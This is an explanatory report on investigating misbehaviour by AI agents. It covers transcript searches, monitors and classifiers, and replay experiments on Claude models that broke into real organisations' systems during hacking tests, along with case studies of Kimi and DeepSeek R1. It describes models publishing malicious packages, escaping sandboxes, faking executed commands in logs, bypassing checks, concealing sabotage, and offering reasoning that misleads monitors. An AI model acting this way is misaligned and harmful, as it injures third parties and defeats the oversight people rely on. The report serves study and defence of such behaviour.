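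Their evidence of how common these gaps are is partly indirect. They cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model, but they acknowledge that this measures security, not auditability. They have more direct evidence that better logging adds little delay. A program that checks, records and signs each tool call before it runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model usually takes seconds to respond. However, the program recorded the full chain of delegation less reliably than it recorded which agent made the call.

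Signing a log entry makes later changes detectable, but the entry may already be false when it is signed. Wijk and colleagues found that during the attack on Hugging Face, agents learned to run a different command from the one they appeared to run. If the logging software signs the apparent command, the entry will be false even though its signature is valid.

Even an accurate log usually records what each step did but not what the step relied on. The reviewer has to infer those dependencies, so a log could meet all five requirements without showing why the agent acted as it did.

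### Searching 481 million transcripts

Careful reading works for one run, but a company may have millions to review. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked for cases in which its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises against fictional ones. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

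In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The fourth incident wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it.

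Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

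Finding the known incidents again is a sensible check, but four cases can't establish much. A search with an independent two-in-three chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 20% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incident.

The filter also limits what the reviewer can find. A model that sabotages work inside its own company, as Gemini did with its file of zeros, may never use a web address. Anthropic's result is therefore stronger evidence against further break-ins over the internet than against other serious misconduct in the 481 million transcripts.

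Errors in the two stages compound. If the filter passes on 95% of real incidents and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. False alarms also increase with the number of transcripts. If the reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have about 9,200 false alarms to read from 9.2 million transcripts. Raising the threshold for an alarm would shorten the list but could drop a real incident.

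### What reviewers see and what they are told to ignore

A model reviewer can be given the whole trajectory and still misjudge it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic tested whether a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 would have caught this. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

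Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't work in every case. In the incident with an unreleased research model, the monitor reacted to what the model wrote after the model noticed the harm it had done, not to its tool calls or their results. Without that text, the monitor would probably have missed the attack. A company could review each run both with and without the reasoning and investigate an alarm from either review, but it would get more false alarms.

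After a separate incident with the same model at AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also warned that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make monitoring harder. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation had a related weakness, since they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing.

What a reviewer flags also depends on its instructions. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks proposed actions before they run. In Anthropic's test, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those in the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow. Another set of classifiers, which block hacking in general, flagged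 more than 40% of the turns in all three incidents and would have stopped every attack. But many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the internet, while they were still doing the assigned exercise, so a flag from these classifiers doesn't distinguish the assigned hacking from the real break-in.

Anthropic's researchers couldn't check every verdict of their AI graders by hand, so they trusted comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. A grader that is too strict or too lenient in one condition will usually be so in the other. Likewise, the jump from 1% to 50% is better evidence that the reasoning swayed the monitor than either figure is of how much of the run was harmful.

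### The same steps for different reasons

A careful reader with a perfect log may still be unable to determine an agent's motive. In the GitHub upload case, OpenAI's model spent an hour getting out of its sandbox, so it did not act by accident.

The sequence of steps doesn't show why the model didn't follow the instruction to post only to Slack. The model may have forgotten it, which is plausible because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It may have remembered the instruction but thought that the contest's rules took priority. Or it may have known that the user would object and gone ahead because the task seemed unfinished without a submission. If all three explanations make these steps equally likely, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and reading the sequence more closely can't distinguish them.

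If misalignment depends on what the model knew, the upload counts as misalignment only under the third account. A reading of motive can easily shift. Anthropic revised its first account of its incidents within weeks, although the recorded actions had not changed.

A reminder of the Slack rule just before the upload should stop a model that had forgotten it, but might not stop one that had decided to ignore it. The recorded run contains no such reminder, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the model forgot the rule or decided to ignore it.

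## What stated reasoning adds and when it misleads

The chain of thought may show whether the model behind the GitHub upload forgot its instruction or chose to ignore it. Its value depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the action. An unfaithful chain of thought may omit something that influenced the model. It may also give reasons that the model settled on because they let it continue, which leaves a reviewer with a detailed, coherent explanation that is wrong.

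Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines this problem in Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had based its first explanation of the break-ins on what the models wrote about their situation, but it withdrew that explanation six weeks later.

### Three break-ins

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a flag. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope.

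Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of its fictional target company regularly installed a Python package, and noticed that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI. It decided to publish malicious code under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, wanted a phone number to get the email address, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted, and published the package around its 1,400th action. When a security company's scanner installed the package and leaked its credentials, Mythos 5 used them to enter the security company's database. Throughout, its reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

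An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system, which it believed was another competitor's target. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

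Claude Opus 4.7 searched for its fictional target company and found a real one with nearly the same name. It wrote that the website was real and had real users, but still assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account.

A tally of "unauthorised access" would treat these cases alike. Each model has one incident, but Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the six runs, because it attacked the same company in four runs of the same test. Neither count matches the judgement of Anthropic, which is most worried about the single run by Mythos 5.

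### The July explanation

In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable given their prompt, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, had continued after recognising a real system, whereas the newest had stopped. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful pattern but warned that three uncontrolled cases could not establish it.

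The same report contained signs of a problem with Mythos 5's account. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and was not okay. It then dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the correct date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

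Anthropic had hurried to disclose the incidents, and in September it acknowledged that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, for which its only evidence was what the models had written. One of its automated monitors also treated Mythos 5's account as true until researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript.

The large number of statements makes them easy to mistake for strong evidence. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points in the run. A model that had honestly misread the evidence would write this, but so would a model that needed a reason to continue. If both are about equally likely to write it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and each statement, including the 234th, does little to distinguish between them.

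### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model each tool output from the run on its own. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

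Bias may not explain the whole gap. The fresh instances were answering a direct question and had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. Even an unbiased reader of that prompt should give little weight to a single realistic detail. Suppose the reader starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the probability to only about 2%, but seven independent signs multiply the odds by 128, which makes the real internet more likely than not. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven signs, yet its stated confidence that the internet was real fell.

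The researchers tracked that confidence by pausing the transcript at many points and asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package. The prompt had not changed, so it cannot explain the fall.

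Then the harness compacted the history a second time, replacing it with a summary, and the figure jumped to about 40%. Nothing had happened on the internet to justify the change. The model's answers evidently depended a good deal on how much of its earlier activity was in its context.

Confronting the model made its answers less consistent. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or reduce what it was doing. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. The question contained no new evidence about the target, so at least one of the two answers was not an honest report of what the model believed.

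Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when it thought that its operators would not read the answer. Describing the question as a private note raised these admissions from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That may be right, but the word "private" also implies that there is something to confess, which could explain some of the extra admissions. A related comparison provides even weaker evidence, with the model acknowledging harm in 13% of answers right after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions.

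The wording of a follow-up question can affect the answer. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different response than a pointed question about whether the model was on the real internet. The model also generates its answer from a transcript that now includes the question, so the answer can differ from whatever guided the original action. Comparing answers to the same question at different points is more informative than reading any single answer, because the wording stays fixed.

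### What Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed

Actions provide a check that does not depend on how the model describes itself. Anthropic used resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded trajectory, often after an edit, and collecting many continuations. One starting point was action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. The researchers added details such as certificate information to the preceding output that made the internet look more clearly real or more clearly simulated.

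When the researchers added signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. Yet the model went ahead with the upload in about 45% of continuations whether they added signs of reality, signs of simulation or nothing. In one continuation, it wrote that the target looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had gone ahead because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made uploads rarer.

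A more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. When one line of the output said that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original upload route. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So the model was not indifferent to attacking real systems. It seems to have needed only a little doubt that the host was real to keep going, and certificates and domain names, unlike the explicit statement, left enough.

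The researchers also inserted a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the point of resampling | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Forgetting probably doesn't explain a drop of 35 percentage points after a single turn. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction. The test's design may exaggerate this effect. If the turns after the reminder came from the original recording, Mythos 5 was reading a history in which it appeared to have already ignored the reminder. A model that stopped at once in a live run would never have produced those turns. In that case, the 40% measures how readily the model continues a pattern more than how long a real reminder would last.

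Resampling has other weaknesses. A Claude model invented the tool outputs in the longer continuations, and these may not have resembled the original environment closely enough. The replays also kept the earlier part of the run, so some of the bad behaviour may have been a continuation of what the model found there. AI graders classified most of the results, so, as in the monitor tests, the jump from 11% to 88% is more reliable than either number alone.

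Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The resampling results seem more useful for the narrower question of whether a stated belief drove the behaviour, because they do not depend on the model's own account of its reasons.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. It used tools that analyze activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a descriptive paragraph. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

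Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

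These results agree with the follow-up answers, but they would be weak evidence on their own. The autoencoder can produce false output, so interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often it produces the same signal when a model is in a simulation and correctly says so. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and uncertainty about something else in the sentence might produce the same words.

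The descriptions of motive are even harder to interpret. In 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless, the autoencoder consistently described it as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

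### Testing the other two accounts

The research model's reasoning was biased too, but less so. In its chain of thought, it labelled 31% of the evidence from its long deliberation as real and 38% as simulated, while a separate instance that saw the same pieces one at a time judged 66% to be real. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a rare error. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily conceded the bias, doing so at least partly in every answer. However, the question was worded to invite agreement and included the accusation that the model had explained away unwelcome results.

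The model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be unusual. In replays from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 300 about 82%. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

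There is good evidence that the model's written reasoning affected its actions. When researchers began that reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off in every replay. It backed off in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that the internet was simulated. These replays do not show how the model came to write its original reasoning, which is where the bias entered.

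Another experiment helps explain why the model looked so hard for signs of a simulation. The researchers changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty. When they replayed the run from the point where the model lost its target, it gave up within four turns every time. When they replayed it from the later point where the model had deliberated about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. A model that wanted to attack other companies would have had no reason to give up. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but a fault in the harness blocked the command, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

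Opus 4.7 gave a different reason for continuing, and the evidence supported that reason better. When asked during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. If this explains why it continued, more proof that the company existed should not change its behaviour, but a sign that the attack was unauthorised should make it stop.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system | Replays in which it went beyond reading |
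|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The behaviour followed the stated reason closely, so the reason is a somewhat credible explanation. It does not excuse the model, which questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 acknowledged every time that it had none. This shows that it could work out the right answer when prompted, but not that it had the same thought during the attack, because the question strongly suggests the answer.

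### A second incident with Mythos 5

UK AISI also had problems with Mythos 5 in July. Its study provides an outside check on Anthropic's findings, though the two teams shared transcripts and discussed results. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such cases across all the models it tested, but most came from a single line of activity by one agent. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

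Järviniemi and colleagues restarted this run in a simulated environment from a summary of the model's work so far. To the summary they added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue. When asked, with about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. When allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 additions, counting preparation of the next step as continuing. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

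This result fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line ended the upload. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan, while AISI put the facts in a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. In both studies, the model could state the right answer and still act against it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

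The gap also appears in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the researchers' comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, so a reviewer who relied on that question alone would have missed it in the others.

What a model leaves out of its reasoning is also a poor guide to what it knows. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, a reviewer would find no sentence to quote as proof that the model knew of the danger, although the same models could state it when somebody raised it.

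Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the person it was attacking must be fake, because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking an uninvolved person. That argument assumes that the attack was part of an exercise, which was the point in doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Confusion alone should produce some errors in the other direction. A lack of ability does not explain the errors either, since Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did.

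Stated reasoning was most useful in runs where the model didn't attempt an attack. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a 0% rate of trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly said that this would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles. This makes GPT-5.5 more concerning in settings where the attack is easier, a difference that can't be seen from the rates alone. The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, so the good reasons they gave may partly reflect that suspicion.

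### What remains uncertain about the motive

Anthropic concludes that the models showed biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence selectively to favour what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they had a goal beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The order of Mythos 5's actions supports the finding that it had no further goal. Its search for cryptocurrency, which looks sinister in isolation, was a step in the exercise: it needed the money for a phone number, the number for an account, and the account for the package that was supposed to reach the flag.

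Mythos 5 can be called reckless without settling what it believed, because a model that puts the chance of attacking a stranger at 5% and carries on without checking is reckless even if the estimate is sincere. Whether it was misaligned is harder to judge. If misalignment requires knowing that an action violates the user's intent, a sincere belief in the simulation would make the upload a mistake, however poor the reasoning behind it. Anthropic calls it misalignment because the bias in the model's reasoning consistently favored completing the task. That description seems more useful for deciding what to fix, since more evidence would do little good if the model explains it away.

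In Anthropic's own replication, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 simulated runs. In every such run, it had expressed the view that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. This belief may have made the harm seem acceptable, or the model may have adopted the belief to justify completing the task. Either would explain why the belief appeared in every harmful run, so the pattern can't show which happened. The belief was also correct in this case, since the runs were simulated.

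The origin of the bias is also unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, whether or not the conclusions are true. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on mock websites by noting that the sites were not real. But these episodes became rarer as training went on, which would be unexpected if training were rewarding them. A version of the model trained on more tasks designed to teach it when to stop had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released version. Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

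Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account. The company has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, with access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts.

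## How changing one condition at a time tests a suspected goal

Anthropic could check whether the model's stated belief affected its actions in the Mythos 5 run by replaying the run with one detail changed. Researchers have begun to call this kind of investigation model forensics. *Model Incrimination* describes a protocol in which investigators read the chain of thought for hypotheses about what drove the model, then test them by changing its prompt or environment. They can't check their conclusions against the model's true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

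### From a hypothesis to a comparison of rates

An investigation runs roughly as follows:

1. Read several runs in full, including the reasoning, and list the motives that could explain the action.
2. For each motive, find a change to the prompt or environment that should make the action rarer if that motive drives it, and should make little difference otherwise.
3. Make that change and no other, run both versions many times, and compare how often the agent acts that way.
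4. Check the result with a method that is likely to go wrong for different reasons.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still help investigators form hypotheses about an agent's goal, since a false hypothesis should fail its test. But they won't test a motive that doesn't appear in the reasoning and that they don't think of themselves.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the third step. The model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including its first input, then adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. It might have been bad at the arithmetic, or the names "max" and "min" might have misled it. Renaming the inputs "a" and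 "b" leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so it should help only if the names were the problem. With the new names, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole process. One model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the explanation. Each case costs about $1 to $2. The researchers trust the measured rates but not the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong.

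Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If a change cuts a behaviour from 65% to 35% of runs, 50 runs of each version are usually enough to distinguish the effect from chance. Detecting a cut from 65% to 59% takes more than 1,000 runs of each.

Aditya and Gerson give a good example of the fourth step, using the model DeepSeek R1. During a simple maths test, R1 found a note from an earlier instance of itself, which had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. After the test, R1 had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it hid the sabotage in 46.9% of runs. It may have done so because it objected to the weapons, or to stay consistent with what the earlier instance had done.

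When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, R1 hid the tampering in only 7.4% of runs. The weapons were the same in both versions, so an objection to them can't explain the difference. R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so greater trust in a note from itself probably doesn't explain it either. In a further control, the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 hid that in one run out of 86, so it evidently understood that the question covered the note.

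Aditya and Gerson then resampled parts of R1's reasoning. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence about being the same model as the note's author, they made it generate a different one. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This method leaves the prompt unchanged, so a badly chosen edit to the note can't distort the result. The remaining 33.0% is still far above 7.4%, which suggests that these sentences account for only part of the effect.

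### Why Kimi K2.5 exposed a surveillance client

Most cases have more than two candidate motives. In Aditya and Gerson's most detailed case, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. A legal review in the company's files showed that 73% of its revenue came from a government security agency in Myanmar that used the company's product to track the Rohingya minority. Kimi could polish the email as instructed, refuse, or tell the investors about the client. It told them in 65% of runs.

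Kimi's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, the risk to investors and the company's reputation. It also mentioned that the work was part of an automated process whose logs people seldom checked. Aditya and Gerson count this last point as an enabling factor, which makes Kimi more likely to act on a concern it already has. They edited the files and prompt to test each possibility.

| Change to the files or prompt | Runs in which Kimi told the investors |
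|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention of an automated process | 51% |
| The review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review says that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Telling investors would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Several of the factors removed together | about 3% |

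Removing the ethical content had nearly three times the effect of changing any other single motive, but more than half of the disclosures remained. They nearly disappeared only when the researchers removed several factors at once. Kimi apparently had several reasons to disclose, and often one of them was enough.

Protecting the company seems to have mattered little to Kimi. Warning it that disclosure would probably destroy the company lowered the disclosure rate by only eight percentage points, and a milder warning of significant damage lowered it by one point. If Kimi had been disclosing the client for the company's own good, the first warning should have stopped it.

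Counting the reasons that Kimi gave would have produced a different ranking. In one version of the test, it had to justify each change to the email. In the runs where it disclosed the client, its justifications mentioned protecting investors 100% of the time and legal compliance 97% of the time. Ethical concerns, the motive with the largest measured effect, came third at 84%. A model can easily list every consideration that favours what it is doing, so nearly every reason gets a high count. When Aditya and Gerson made Kimi rank its five main motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments.

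But the effect of removing a motive can understate its strength. If either of two reasons is enough for an agent to act, removing one won't change what the agent does, however much it cares about that reason. Investor protection could therefore have mattered more to Kimi than the 11-point drop suggests.

A second set of experiments supports this. Aditya and Gerson kept the company's files the same and changed the email's recipient. Kimi disclosed the client to the company's board in 88% of runs, to new investors in 65% and to a possible buyer in 56%. The rate was much lower for a reporter (29%), a licensing regulator (23%), an internal newsletter (16%) and the company's landlords (11%). If Kimi's main goal had been to stop the surveillance, the rates for the reporter and the regulator should have been among the highest. Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi's goal was to protect people who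 were about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts.

A simpler explanation also fits this order well. People expect a funding email or a board paper, but not a letter to a landlord, to cover serious legal risks. A model that had only learned what each kind of document normally contains might produce much the same ranking. When the researchers asked Kimi why it had told the investors, it chose protecting them over holding the company to account in all 70 cases. However, neither option mentioned convention, and one described in detail how silence could harm the investor. A better test would be an email to someone who has money at stake but would not normally hear about legal problems.

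### Shortcuts and the search for a cover-up

In another case from *Model Incrimination*, investigators tested whether a model knew it was doing wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up an automatic check that runs before anyone can save a change to a software library, and then save a small file. The check looks for type errors, such as using text where the program needs a number. The library already contained a great many of these errors, so the check blocked Kimi's file. Kimi could either fix every error or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

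In its reasoning, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. If effort was the reason it took the shortcut, it should have done so steadily less often as the number of errors fell, and it did. Alternatively, Kimi might have wrongly believed that it was supposed to leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when researchers described the situation as somebody else's, but it never did. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that Kimi was avoiding tedious work.

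To test whether Kimi knew that the user would object, the investigators gave it a chance to hide what it had done. It could choose a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, or a broad one, which would find it. A model trying to hide the shortcut would be expected to choose the narrow review more often after taking it than after fixing all the errors, but the investigators found no such difference.

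This failure to find a cover-up is much weaker evidence than the earlier results. Kimi may have suspected a test, or not understood that the narrow review would miss the shortcut. It may also have known that the user would object to the shortcut but been unwilling to hide it. If the review test exposed a guilty model 40% of the time and never implicated an innocent one, a positive result would prove guilt. A negative result would be only about 1.7 times as likely from an innocent model as from a guilty one (100% versus 60%).

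### Choosing conditions in which the goals come apart

The shortcut experiment worked because an agent avoiding effort and an agent with a mistaken belief should behave differently as the number of errors falls. Goals are harder to tell apart when they lead to the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers prompted a model to play characters of different moral types and trained a classifier to identify each character's type from its behaviour. The classifier did best on evil characters and often confused good ones with neutral ones. Altruism, convention and self-interest can all lead an agent to help, so seeing it help again doesn't distinguish them. The paper acknowledges that the evil characters may also have been easy to spot because the model's safety training made it play them awkwardly.

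*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) is about how to arrange an environment so that an observer can quickly tell where an agent is heading. It assumes that the agent takes an optimal route to one of several known goals. The paper introduces a measure called *worst-case distinctiveness*, which is the largest number of steps the agent can take before an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing.

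In the grid below, an agent starts at S and wants to reach either A or B, moving one square at a time.

```
A . . . B
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . # . .
. . S . .
```

Suppose the square marked # is open. Each goal is six steps away, four up and two to the side. The agent can go straight up for four steps and still be on a shortest route to both goals, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. An observer whose recordings always stop after four steps may learn nothing about the goal, however many recordings there are. If # is a wall instead, the agent has to step left or right first, which reveals its goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. Both routes are still six steps long. Keren and colleagues look for changes like this, which make the goals easier to recognise without making any of them harder to reach.

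The two invented coding agents behaved alike until one found the expected outputs at its 41st file read. A tester could put that file in the first folder the agent opens and then watch only a few steps. In the shutdown quiz, a wish to survive and a wish to finish the quiz led to the same action until researchers moved the shutdown to after the last answer. Observing an agent in several environments also narrows down its possible rewards, because rewards that lead to the same actions in one environment can lead to different actions in another.

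The measure assumes that the agent's goal is on the observer's list and that the agent isn't trying to deceive the observer. If the goal isn't on the list, the agent's first step may be misleading. An agent that wanted to deceive the observer could step right and then double back to A, which would take only two extra steps.

### A definition of intention that can be tested

Most discussions of an agent's intent leave the word undefined. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a common weakness of research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI. They note that intention is hard to define formally because it depends on an agent's goals, its beliefs and what it would have done in other circumstances.

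Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base a definition on other circumstances. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. If U is how much the agent values the result, the condition is

E[U | action] ≤ E[U | alternative, with the outcome guaranteed]

Suppose passing the visible tests is worth 10 to the agent that copies the expected outputs, and the effort of copying subtracts 1. Copying is then worth 9, and stopping without passing is worth 0. If the tests were certain to pass whatever the agent did, stopping would be worth 10, so the agent would stop. It therefore copies in order to pass the tests. Copying also produces a program that fails on new inputs. If that failure were guaranteed whatever the agent did and nothing else changed, stopping would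 still be worth 0, and the agent would still copy. The failure is therefore an unintended side effect, even if the agent foresaw it.

The inequality alone could let almost anything count as intended, because guaranteeing both that the tests pass and that it rains tomorrow also satisfies it. Ward and colleagues therefore count only outcomes in a minimal set that satisfies the inequality. Rain is excluded because the inequality holds without it.

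An experimenter can check this by telling the agent that its tests will count as passed whatever it does. If the agent then stops copying, that is evidence that it was copying to pass. This works only if the agent believes the guarantee. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags, but this had no effect on what they did because they didn't know it. The definition covers only what the agent was trying to bring about, so a reviewer has to establish separately whether it knew that the user would object.

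### Comparing matched tasks

Rates are most useful when an experimenter controls the conditions under which they are measured. Suppose a company suspects that its model works less hard on safety research. The company gives the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items under the first description and 16% under the second.

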